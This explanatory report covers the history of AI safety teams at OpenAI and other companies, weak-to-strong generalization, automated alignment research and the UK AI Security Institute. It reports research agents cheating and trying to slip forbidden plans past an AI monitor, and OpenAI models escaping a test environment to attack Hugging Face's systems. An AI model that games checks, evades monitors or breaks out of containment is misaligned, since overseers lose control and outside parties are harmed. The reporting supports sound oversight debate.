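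The researchers also found that students could overfit to their supervisors. When a student was much larger than its supervisor, it often improved at first and then got worse as it learned the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping training when the student performed best would have helped, but finding that point requires the correct answers, which nobody would have when supervising a superhuman system.

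Burns and colleagues thought the results encouraging, but concluded that human feedback alone would probably work poorly on superhuman models. They also gave two reasons their experiment was too easy. Human errors may be easier for a future AI to imitate than a small model's errors are for a large one, because the AI will have been trained on a great deal of writing about how people think. The large models' training data also included examples of people performing at the level the test required, whereas nobody can give a superhuman system examples of superhuman work. The models tested are now several generations old, so the percentages are of historical interest. The experimental design has lasted better, partly because anyone with two models of different sizes can use it.

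### The board crisis and the resignations

By the time that paper appeared, the team had effectively lost Sutskever, one of its leaders. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal and gave Altman the news.

Sutskever testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. He said he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year and had compiled evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). He added that Altman's conduct did not help with any grand goal, including building AI safely. Helen Toner, another former board member, also described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026).

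The staff rebelled against the dismissal. Within days Sutskever said he "deeply regrets" his part in it and threatened to quit unless the board resigned (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*). He later testified that he had changed sides to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board.

Sutskever remained an employee for another six months but never came back to work. Some reports said he was leading the team remotely, but *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites people familiar with the team who denied this and said he had no access to the team's work after Thanksgiving.

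In mid-May 2024 OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure, and Leike resigned the same week. Leike gave his reasons publicly, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power (CNN, 2024). He also appealed to his remaining colleagues to change the company's culture, ending with "I am counting on you" (Goldman, 2024). Sutskever gave a different reason in a 2025 deposition quoted by Calcalist, saying he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better.

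OpenAI told the team's remaining members, about 25 in all, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and set out an approach to safety that put less weight on theoretical work about future systems and more on testing the models OpenAI was developing, with "a very tight feedback loop".

The reorganization moved safety researchers from a separate group into OpenAI's main research division. A Lawfare article argued that the best explanation was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was more open to the change but thought the critics had good reason to be skeptical. Researchers who work beside the people training a model can find problems sooner and get them fixed, but they also have managers with other priorities. After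 May 2024, no team at OpenAI had superintelligence as its only job.

The evidence doesn't fully support the Lawfare explanation. The team's senior leader had just tried and failed to remove the chief executive, and a company might break up a team for that reason, whatever it thought about extinction risk. OpenAI has continued to reorganize its safety staff, although it disputes a report that it disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

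### Did the team get its computing power?

Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, spoke to six people familiar with the team's work. All six said the team never received close to 20% of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It got a much smaller share through the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter. Researchers could also ask for more between reviews, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn.

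The sources had reason to stay anonymous, because OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements that let it take back their equity, often a large part of their pay, if they criticized the company. Altman said that the provision embarrassed him and that OpenAI had never used it. Leike's public posts support the sources' main claim, that the team was short of computing power.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the promise was vague. One source said the team never learned whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% at first with most of it in the fourth year. At 5% a year, the team should have received about 4% during its ten months. Kahn gives no figure for what it did receive, so the team may have received more or less than that. If most of the computing power was due in the fourth year, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise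 when it dissolved the team.

The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered 20% of the computing capacity OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and OpenAI kept buying chips. If the company's capacity tripled, that amount would be less than 7% of the new total.

In the summer of 2024, a group of US senators asked OpenAI about the pledge in a letter published by Senator Schatz's office. They asked what steps it was taking to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety research and, if it was not doing so, what the actual percentage was. OpenAI replied that it was keeping the commitment and had always meant it for safety work across the company, not for one team. Altman wrote the same in a 1 August post quoted by NDTV.

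The original announcement partly supports Altman. OpenAI had promised the computing power for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". It called the new team its main research bet but expected many other teams to contribute, so the team never had an exclusive claim to the computing power. But the announcement also described the team's work as additional to OpenAI's existing efforts to make current models like ChatGPT safer. Altman's phrase a year later, "safety efforts across the entire company", seems to include those efforts. Counting them makes the promise much easier to keep, since a company has to test and fix its products anyway.

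Kahn's sources also disagreed about when the team's trouble getting computing power started. Five said that access got worse after the board crisis, and they thought Sutskever had been the only member with enough influence to argue for the team's share. One said the shortage went back to the beginning. If that source is right, the crisis made an existing problem worse, and the team might have failed to get its 20% even with Sutskever present.

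### Where the members went

The team's two leaders went to different places, and the other members first moved to new jobs inside OpenAI. GovAI, by contrast, had left Oxford as a group.

At least four of the weak-to-strong paper's twelve authors have left OpenAI. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Levy, an OpenAI colleague who was not among the twelve, and Daniel Gross, formerly of Apple. The founders called building safe superintelligence their "sole focus" (Fortune, 2024). Leike went to Anthropic, a rival AI company, where Jan Hendrik Kirchner also works. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had also contributed to the 2023 announcement, founded an investment fund. Bowen Baker appears to have stayed at OpenAI, since he was still writing papers in late 2025 with Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as the company's chief scientist.

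Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that by August 2024 OpenAI had lost nearly half its staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person. This is the best available count, but it includes people from outside the Superalignment team. Kahn had already counted at least six safety researchers from various teams who left in the months around the two leaders' resignations. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had "gradually lost trust" in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly.

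Neither number shows how many of the 25 reassigned members left, or how many of those who stayed still worked on superintelligence.

### Who took up the research

Other researchers quickly adopted weak-to-strong generalization. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* appeared in May 2024, the month OpenAI dissolved the team. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives mathematical limits on how far a student model can outdo its supervisor. Its main conclusions are that the supervisor must be fairly good, that its confidence must match its accuracy, and that training the student too much on the supervisor's labels does harm. OpenAI's team had seen that harm in its experiments.

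The automated alignment researcher took longer because it needed AI agents that could run experiments on their own. Its clearest descendant is Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which uses OpenAI's old name for the system and cites the 2023 announcement in its first sentence. Kirchner worked on both the OpenAI and Anthropic projects.

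AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten known faults in small, freely available models. One was sycophancy, where a model gives up a correct answer because the user believes something else. Others included deception, power seeking and obeying harmful requests disguised by a trick.

For each fault, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each chose a method, wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results, and submitted its code to an AI monitor. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program scored the outcome and posted it where all five could read it, and the agent began again.

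The score, similar to the 2023 measure, is the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one that a method closes. Each fault had three to five tests, and the researchers combined them so that a method scored zero if it failed to improve the result on even one. They rejected methods that made a model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents could not train on test questions or have a stronger model write the training examples.

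For all ten faults, the top-ranked method also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly held up in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The faults became less common but did not disappear. In some of the sycophancy runs, for example, the agents closed between a fifth and a third of the gap.

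The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods, giving them up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven faults for which people had submitted one, after about six hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the people got one attempt and could not revise their ideas, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts and will include some luck. More surprisingly, agents given a human proposal as a starting point did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

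One experiment comes close to the 2023 plan of using each generation of models to align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 had to correct all ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, it raised the model's score on an alignment audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The small difference in capability makes this a much easier test than having a GPT-2-level model supervise GPT-4.

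The researchers flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts (2.4%) as cheating. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method in case it scored higher by chance, but in eight it tried to get a forbidden plan past the monitor. None of the methods the researchers reported came from a flagged attempt.

Anthropic now pursues the idea of training AI systems to do alignment research, with the same name, the same general approach and at least one of the same people. But the idea predates the Superalignment team. It was one of the three aims of the group that Leike ran before July 2023, and Burns and colleagues trace the plan of aligning models in stages back to 2018. Once agents could write code and run experiments, some laboratory would probably have tried this even if OpenAI had never set up the team. The team's contribution is easier to see in weak-to-strong generalization, a problem that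 later papers call by the name the team gave it.

The hardest part of the 2023 plan also remains undone. OpenAI wanted an automated researcher for problems where people cannot judge the answer. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose faults that existing tests can measure, and they warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains that even if no AI system sabotages the work, automated research could contain serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A company could then release a dangerous system believing it was safe, and a good score on a sycophancy test does little to rule this out.

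### What stayed at OpenAI

The researchers who left took their skills and published methods with them, and the team had released code for its main experiment. They could not take the GPT-4 models the team had used, or the private data about which answers ChatGPT's users preferred. The most discouraging weak-to-strong results depended on that data, so outsiders can repeat the general experiment but not that part of it.

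Above all, they could not take their claim on OpenAI's computing power with them. OpenAI had promised that power for work on a research problem and, in practice, to a team led by a co-founder. Once both leaders had left, the company could decide what counted towards the 20%, and no contract gave former members a right to object. Sutskever had to start again by raising money from investors. His company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised more than $3 billion by late 2025, a sum few departing researchers could hope to raise.

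This loss matters most for research on faults that are slow to appear, because cheap experiments are possible only for faults that show up quickly. In the Anthropic experiments, each attempt took half an hour on one chip, and an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour the researchers paid people. But Chen and colleagues expect that some of the more serious faults will appear only when an AI system works on its own for days, and that finding them reliably will take many long runs. A safety team would again need a large share of some company's chips for that work.

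## Safety teams at AI companies after Superalignment

Since dissolving the Superalignment team in May 2024, OpenAI has disbanded two smaller teams, put its main safety organization under a head of research, and divided the work of another team among several managers. Other companies had broken up similar teams before OpenAI did.

### OpenAI's later reorganizations

OpenAI's main safety teams dated from 2023. According to TechYes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), the head of trust and safety, Dave Willner, stepped down that July, and OpenAI gave up looking for a replacement and split the division into three. The three teams were Superalignment, Safety Systems, which worked on releasing models safely, and Preparedness, which assessed the dangers of new models.

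OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised the company on whether it, and the world, could handle increasingly powerful AI. The team's size and founding date are unclear. On 23 October 2024 its head, Miles Brundage, announced that he was leaving and that the team was ending. Quartz reported that its economists moved under OpenAI's new chief economist and the other members went to other teams. A colleague who had worked closely with Brundage left within weeks, partly because the team had ended.

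Newsio's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness’ resigns* (2024) lists several reasons Brundage gave for leaving. He thought his research would have more impact outside the company, he wanted to be less biased, and he had done what he came to do. He also wrote that no leading AI company was ready for AGI, so he is unlikely to have meant that no work remained on the subject. In a statement carried by NBC DFW, OpenAI praised his plans for independent policy research but did not explain why the team had to end when he left. Brundage later founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies.

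A month before that announcement, Altman had put Joshua Achiam in charge of a new Mission Alignment team, which lasted about 16 months. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported that OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and that Achiam would become "chief futurist". *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) reported on 11 February that OpenAI had confirmed the change to TechCrunch. According to Particle's *OpenAI Disbands Mission Alignment Team, Elevates Josh Achiam to Chief Futurist*, the company called the change routine but did not specify where the members had gone.

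How much this mattered depends on what the team did, and accounts of that differ. Platformer describes a group that promoted OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Ropek quotes the company's description of the work as keeping AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". If Platformer's description is closer, OpenAI lost some internal advocates but probably not much capacity to test its models.

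The changes of summer 2026 affected many more people. In July the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left after two years. OpenAI's safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). Stan counts this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI has placed safety under a research lead. A spokesperson argued that good safety decisions require understanding what the models can do, and that good research decisions require understanding the risks, according to 金融界's *OpenAI安全系统负责人海德克即将离职* (2026), a Chinese summary of Business Insider's reporting. The summary also lists eight leaders who had left OpenAI's safety teams in recent years.

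The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of the same month. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and told Constantin that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The newspaper had described much the same arrangement, so they mainly disagree about whether several managers with separate subjects still make up a team. Nobody appears to have lost a job, and the team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, stayed at OpenAI.

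The company presented the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public. Its president, Greg Brockman, also promised "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to Calcalist.

Preparedness had by then lasted almost three years, longer than Superalignment and Mission Alignment combined, even though it kept losing its leaders. OpenAI moved its first head, Aleksander Madry, to other work in July 2024. The newsletter Obsolete reported that his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, quietly stepped down the following spring and announced that he had become an intern at the company. The team probably survived these changes because OpenAI had published a framework that required certain tests before a major release, and somebody had to run them. Superalignment had no such role, so OpenAI could release its next product without it.

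### Meta, Microsoft and Google DeepMind

Microsoft's ethics and society team helped product designers apply the company's principles for responsible AI. It had about 30 members in 2020. A reorganization in October 2022 left about seven, and Microsoft laid off the rest in March 2023 as part of a cut of 10,000 jobs. The company kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the rules, and said it had added people working on responsible AI to its product teams.

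Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, after about four years. Most members joined the group building generative AI products, and others went to AI infrastructure. Meta said it wanted them closer to product development. These two teams worked more on fairness and the effects of current products than on superintelligence, so worries about extinction cannot explain why companies break up safety teams. Both companies were cutting costs and hurrying to release products that could compete with ChatGPT, and the timing suggests that these pressures were the cause.

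Google DeepMind is the main counterexample. DeepMind has had a technical safety team since about 2016, and Leike worked there before he joined OpenAI. The team survived Google's 2023 merger of DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory. The following year it became part of a larger safety and alignment organization, and in April 2025 its researchers published a long account of how they planned to make AGI safe. The team probably survived partly because Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder who had worried about the dangers of AI since before the company existed, stayed at the company, whereas the OpenAI co-founder who backed Superalignment had tried to remove OpenAI's chief executive.

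### Is this just normal reorganization?

OpenAI has grown from fewer than 800 employees in late 2023 to several thousand now. Companies growing that fast reorganize often, and changes like the merger of two sales teams don't make the news. Nobody seems to have compared how long OpenAI's safety teams last with how long its other teams do. If a typical team there lasts 16 months, then Mission Alignment's closure after 16 months was not unusual.

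Spreading safety staff across a company can also do some good, because they then work alongside the people who can fix the problems they find. In 2024 Brundage's economists moved under a chief economist who had his own staff, which may have helped their work.

The risk is that safety becomes a small part of many people's jobs and nobody's main job. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that people focused mainly on AGI safety were "being increasingly marginalized". Constantin's narrower point about Preparedness is that no single team now sees the whole picture. That could matter in a case like the Hugging Face attack, which was partly a cybersecurity problem and partly a failure to keep a system under control. A manager responsible for only one of these might reasonably leave the other to somebody else.

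To find out whether a company has spread its safety work across other teams or ended it, one could track what the members of a disbanded team work on for a year. One could also compare the staff time and computing power spent on the work before and after. Outsiders can rarely get those figures, but they can check whether the company still publishes its safety tests when it releases a model, and whether the tests are as thorough as before. It also matters whether somebody can still delay a launch, and whether that person's manager is responsible for meeting the launch date.

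On this evidence, Microsoft ended at least part of its team's work when it dismissed the people who did it. OpenAI's account of Preparedness is fairly credible, since OpenAI named the subjects and the executive in charge, and outsiders can check whether the tests continue. Its account of Mission Alignment is much weaker, because it is almost impossible to check whether seven unnamed people are doing similar work in unnamed teams.

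### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI also has a safety body that its managers cannot reorganize on their own. Its board created the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, about two weeks after Sutskever and Leike left. Altman, the chief executive, was one of the first members, so he was helping to oversee his own work. He left the committee that September, and the board made it an independent body under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The board also gave it the power to delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with the committee's safety concerns.

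At that stage the board could still have abolished the committee. This became much harder in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, not to oppose the change. They attached conditions:

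- The committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company, and its chair does not sit on the company's own board, though he may attend its meetings.
- It can require safety measures, including a halt to a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not the financial interests of shareholders.
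- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general before it makes major changes to its governance.

Superalignment had none of this protection. State officials could take OpenAI to court if it broke these commitments, but nobody could sue over the 20% of computing power promised to Superalignment. But the committee has only a few part-time members, who rely on OpenAI's employees to tell them what the models can do. If a reorganization weakens the safety teams, the committee keeps its powers but has less information about when to use them.

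There is little public record of what the committee has done. In 2024 it recommended stronger security and more openness about safety work, and it reviewed the safety assessment of o1, a model that OpenAI released that September. It did not prevent the Hugging Face attack. The power to stop releases would not have been enough, because the models did the damage during testing, but the committee also oversees OpenAI's security practices.

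In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model called Astra 6.1, and by early October it had also paused training, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). If the committee forced managers into either decision, that would be the best evidence so far that it works. If managers made both decisions themselves, the committee's power to overrule them remains untested.

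### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led the writing of its safety reports, including 12 launch reports. He explained his resignation in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. A week later, he told NPR that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

Robinson objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. This "guarantees periodic failures", he wrote in a passage quoted by Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), and the failures get larger as the systems become more capable. He wanted the leading AI companies to work with the rigour of a nuclear plant.

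OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. That may well be true, but it doesn't address Robinson's complaint that the damage from each failure is also growing. His criticism also applies however OpenAI arranges its safety staff. If everyone is rushing from one launch to the next, researchers will have little time for careful work whether they are in a product team or a separate department.

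### Should safety researchers leave?

Five days after Robinson's essay, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, published an open letter urging employees of the leading AI companies to quit if safety is their priority. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) argues that safety work inside these companies is not slowing the race between them enough, and sometimes conflicts with their aim of making the next model easier to ship. Bengio does not expect adequate regulation in time. He would rather see researchers work at places without shareholders, such as LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work.

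Bengio is therefore recruiting as well as advising, though that doesn't make him wrong. Some researchers had already reached a similar conclusion. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team shortly before to join the research organization METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he writes that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, because falling behind would hurt them too much.

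The best argument for staying is access. Bengio concedes that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, and Anthropic's experiment on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 depended on such access. Outsiders usually see a model late, if at all, and only on the company's terms. Companies would also replace the people who left, perhaps with others who worry less. Employees can also speak out without resigning. When Coxon left, key members of Anthropic's staff publicly endorsed his view while keeping their jobs. Nolan (2026) considered this new in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

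But access only helps if managers act on what the researchers find. The Superalignment team had access to OpenAI's best models and still could not get the computing power it wanted. Coxon, whom Bengio quotes, described colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and tried only to make their own part of it safe. Benton's choice also shows that researchers who leave may still have some access, since METR investigated the Hugging Face attack from outside OpenAI. But METR needed the company's cooperation to do so, and people inside the company have to argue for that cooperation.

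Bengio's advice therefore seems too general. Someone whose test results can delay a launch has a good reason to stay, and it would be worse if that job went to a person who cared less. A researcher whose reports change nothing gives up much less by leaving. Robinson had one of the more influential safety jobs at OpenAI and still decided he could do more good by resigning.

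## The UK institute: from AI Safety to AI Security

Britain's AI Security Institute has hired former senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute and the taskforce it grew out of have had four names and worked under three prime ministers in less than four years.

### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June. By September it was called the Frontier AI Taskforce, where "frontier" meant the most capable general-purpose models of the day. In November, at the time of the Bletchley Park summit, the government turned it into the AI Safety Institute and kept Hogarth as chair.

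In the founding paper, the UK government argued that it needed to understand AI better to regulate it well. It also complained that companies' own safety research followed no common quality standard.

The institute hired quickly. Its *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, counts more than 30 technical researchers and announces an office in San Francisco, close to the leading American AI companies. Staff had tested publicly available models that April in four areas: cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems. In July Sunak lost a general election, and the institute passed to Keir Starmer's Labour government.

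### What Kyle changed in February 2025

Starmer's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later he explained it in a written statement to Parliament and in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons select committee on science and technology. These two texts changed the mandate from the 2023 plans as follows.

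| Subject | Sunak's government, 2023 | Kyle, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Included | Included, at the head of the list |
| Crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse | Crime in general was part of the remit | A new criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office |
| Bias and discrimination | Included | Excluded |
| Freedom of speech | Not one of the four areas for testing | Excluded |
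| Misinformation and manipulation | Included | Not mentioned |
| Weak safeguards | Included | Not mentioned |
| Loss of control | Included | Missing from the list of main risks, but raised near the end |
| Which models to test | The most advanced | Models "wherever they come from, open or closed" |

In his statement on the AI Security Institute, Kyle told Parliament that the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". Hogarth said much the same. The April 2024 tests mostly support this claim, since none of the four areas tested was bias. But Sunak had asked the institute to look at "social harms like bias and misinformation" as well as extreme risks, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) points out that the institute had even invited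 grant applications on such subjects.

Kyle's two texts also don't quite match. He told Parliament that the staff's work "doesn't centre on" free speech or on deciding what counts as bias, which allows for a little work on both. In the letter to Onwurah, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute "will not focus on" them and that the change brought it into line with what the public expected. This implies that the institute had not always worked only on security.

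The exclusion of free speech is odd, because the institute had never made it a main subject. Kyle may have been reassuring Washington. Meyer thought the new mandate was part of a British effort to align with President Trump. That week Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety. The timing fits this explanation, but Kyle never gave it. His stated reason was domestic. He said the government wanted economic growth from AI and could not have it without dealing with the risks.

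### The criticism and the reply

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body that studies AI's effects on society, said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had cut bias out of the institute's work. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting such harms could turn the public against AI. He did not know whether anyone else in government would now deal with them. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics.

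Meyer asked the government who would monitor bias from then on and had received no answer when his article appeared. Kyle answered that question in his letter, writing that other parts of his department were handling bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies, and through work on AI assurance, which checks that AI products do what their sellers promise.

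This reasonably answers the charge that the government had given up on bias altogether. It doesn't fully answer Birtwistle, because paying others to develop remedies is different from testing each powerful new model for bias before millions of people use it, and only the institute had early access to those models. Kyle's answer also relied on his own department to continue the work, and 17 months later the government announced that it would abolish that department.

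### What the staff worked on afterwards

The institute had not dropped loss of control, although Meyer reasonably read the February press release as a sign that it might have dropped this too. In both of his later texts, Kyle cited the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science led by Yoshua Bengio, and wrote that the country must not ignore risks from "the models themselves".

In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside alignment researchers, with about £15 million from the British and Canadian governments, charities and companies. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in early 2026, and the total rose to £27 million. Part of the money therefore comes from companies whose models the institute tests, which is awkward, though the grants go to outside researchers and not to the testing teams.

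Work on manipulation also continued, although Kyle had not mentioned it. The AI Security Institute's home page features a study of what makes conversational AI persuasive, published in *Science* in December 2025. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political questions with 19 models. How developers trained and instructed a model mattered more than its size, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In June 2026 the institute released RealityTest, a set of tests that check whether an AI system admits it is an AI when a user asks. It covers text and speech in five languages.

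Bias is the only subject that seems to have disappeared from the institute's work. Since the renaming, the institute has featured nothing like its earlier test of career advice for teenagers.

Kyle's instruction to test models from anywhere also led the institute to compare the hacking abilities of freely downloadable models, including the Chinese GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with those of the best closed models, which users can reach only through the company that made them. The open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The gap matters for policy because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. If the gap is five months, a government that learns of a dangerous ability in a closed model has about five months to prepare before anyone can download a model with the same ability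 for free.

The institute published its findings piecemeal for its first two years. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, was its first public account of the trends across all its tests since November 2023. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that models completed under 9% of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks in 2023 and about 50% in 2025. One model in 2025 also completed a task that would normally require up to ten years' experience. The length of some cyber tasks that models could complete alone was doubling roughly every eight months. Models have improved greatly since then, so the percentages are now mainly useful as a record. Few other bodies could have compiled that record, because doing so takes access to successive models and the patience to run comparable tests on all of them.

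### Inspect

The testing software Inspect may turn out to be the most durable thing the institute has made. Testers use Inspect to set a model a task, give it tools, record what it does and score the result. Without shared software, two laboratories can get different results for the same model only because they set up the test differently.

The institute made Inspect open source in the spring of 2024, before the changes of government and name. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent testers now use it, some of them in the United States. In June 2026 the institute released more of the software behind its tests under the name Engineering Playbook. If a future government closed the institute, Inspect's outside users would have a reason to maintain it themselves, although they might struggle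 to replace the engineers who know it best.

### Staff and money

The technical staff more than tripled in about two years, from just over 30 in May 2024 to more than 100. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) still spoke of "over a hundred" technical experts in October 2026, so recent growth is hard to judge. The institute pays less than private companies but tries to make up for it with computing power, early access to new models and what it calls a "unique structure" that lets it work like a start-up inside government. Unlike FHI, it has been able to use its money to hire people.

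The budget is harder to follow from year to year. The £100 million of 2023 was a starting sum, not an annual budget, so the institute's present £66 million a year is not a cut. The institute may also receive more. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the government's latest Budget added £500 million, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review, for purposes that include testing frontier AI. That £500 million must also pay for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, so the institute's share could be large or quite small.

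### Which department it belongs to now

On 24 July, the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) assigned responsibility for the institute to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, a new office that combines the prime minister's staff at No 10 with the core of the Cabinet Office. The institute had been part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose science work had gone to a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade by October. The institute's web pages still had the old department's name at the foot on 30 November 2026.

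The same office houses the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, which shares only its name with the 2023 taskforce. Its job is to spread the use of AI in public services and the economy. Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, chairs it and reports to the prime minister. The Taskforce itself reports to Antonia Romeo, the cabinet secretary and the country's most senior civil servant, and to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, who attends Cabinet.

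The Cabinet Office put the institute and the Taskforce in the same office but described them separately. It did not say that the institute now belongs to the Taskforce, or which official the institute's directors report to. In practice the directors can write directly to the prime minister, as they did in November.

Being close to the prime minister helps a body without legal powers, because companies are more likely to return a call from his office. It also carries a risk, because the institute now shares an office and a minister with the people whose job is to speed up Britain's adoption of AI. This conflict is not new, since its old department had the same two aims, but a prime minister who wanted good news about AI could now put pressure on the testers more directly.

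### What access to models depends on

Companies still give the institute their models voluntarily, partly because they get something in return. The law firm Burges Salmon describes how the institute tested the safeguards of two OpenAI products, GPT‑5 and ChatGPT Agent, against people seeking help with biological weapons. OpenAI supplied versions of the models that do not refuse dangerous requests, which let testers measure the models' knowledge separately from their refusals. It also supplied the written reasoning of the system that monitors conversations for misuse, so testers could see why a trick got past it. Ordinary users have access to neither. The testers found more than a dozen weaknesses, and OpenAI made fixes in response.

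Useful work of this kind did not guarantee the British institute access to new models. On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked AI companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The White House said it wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). On 11 October, 17 days after the Politico report, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

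A company can finish testing a model and release it in less time than that. Test results that arrive after the release can still help with repairs, but they can't inform the decision to release.

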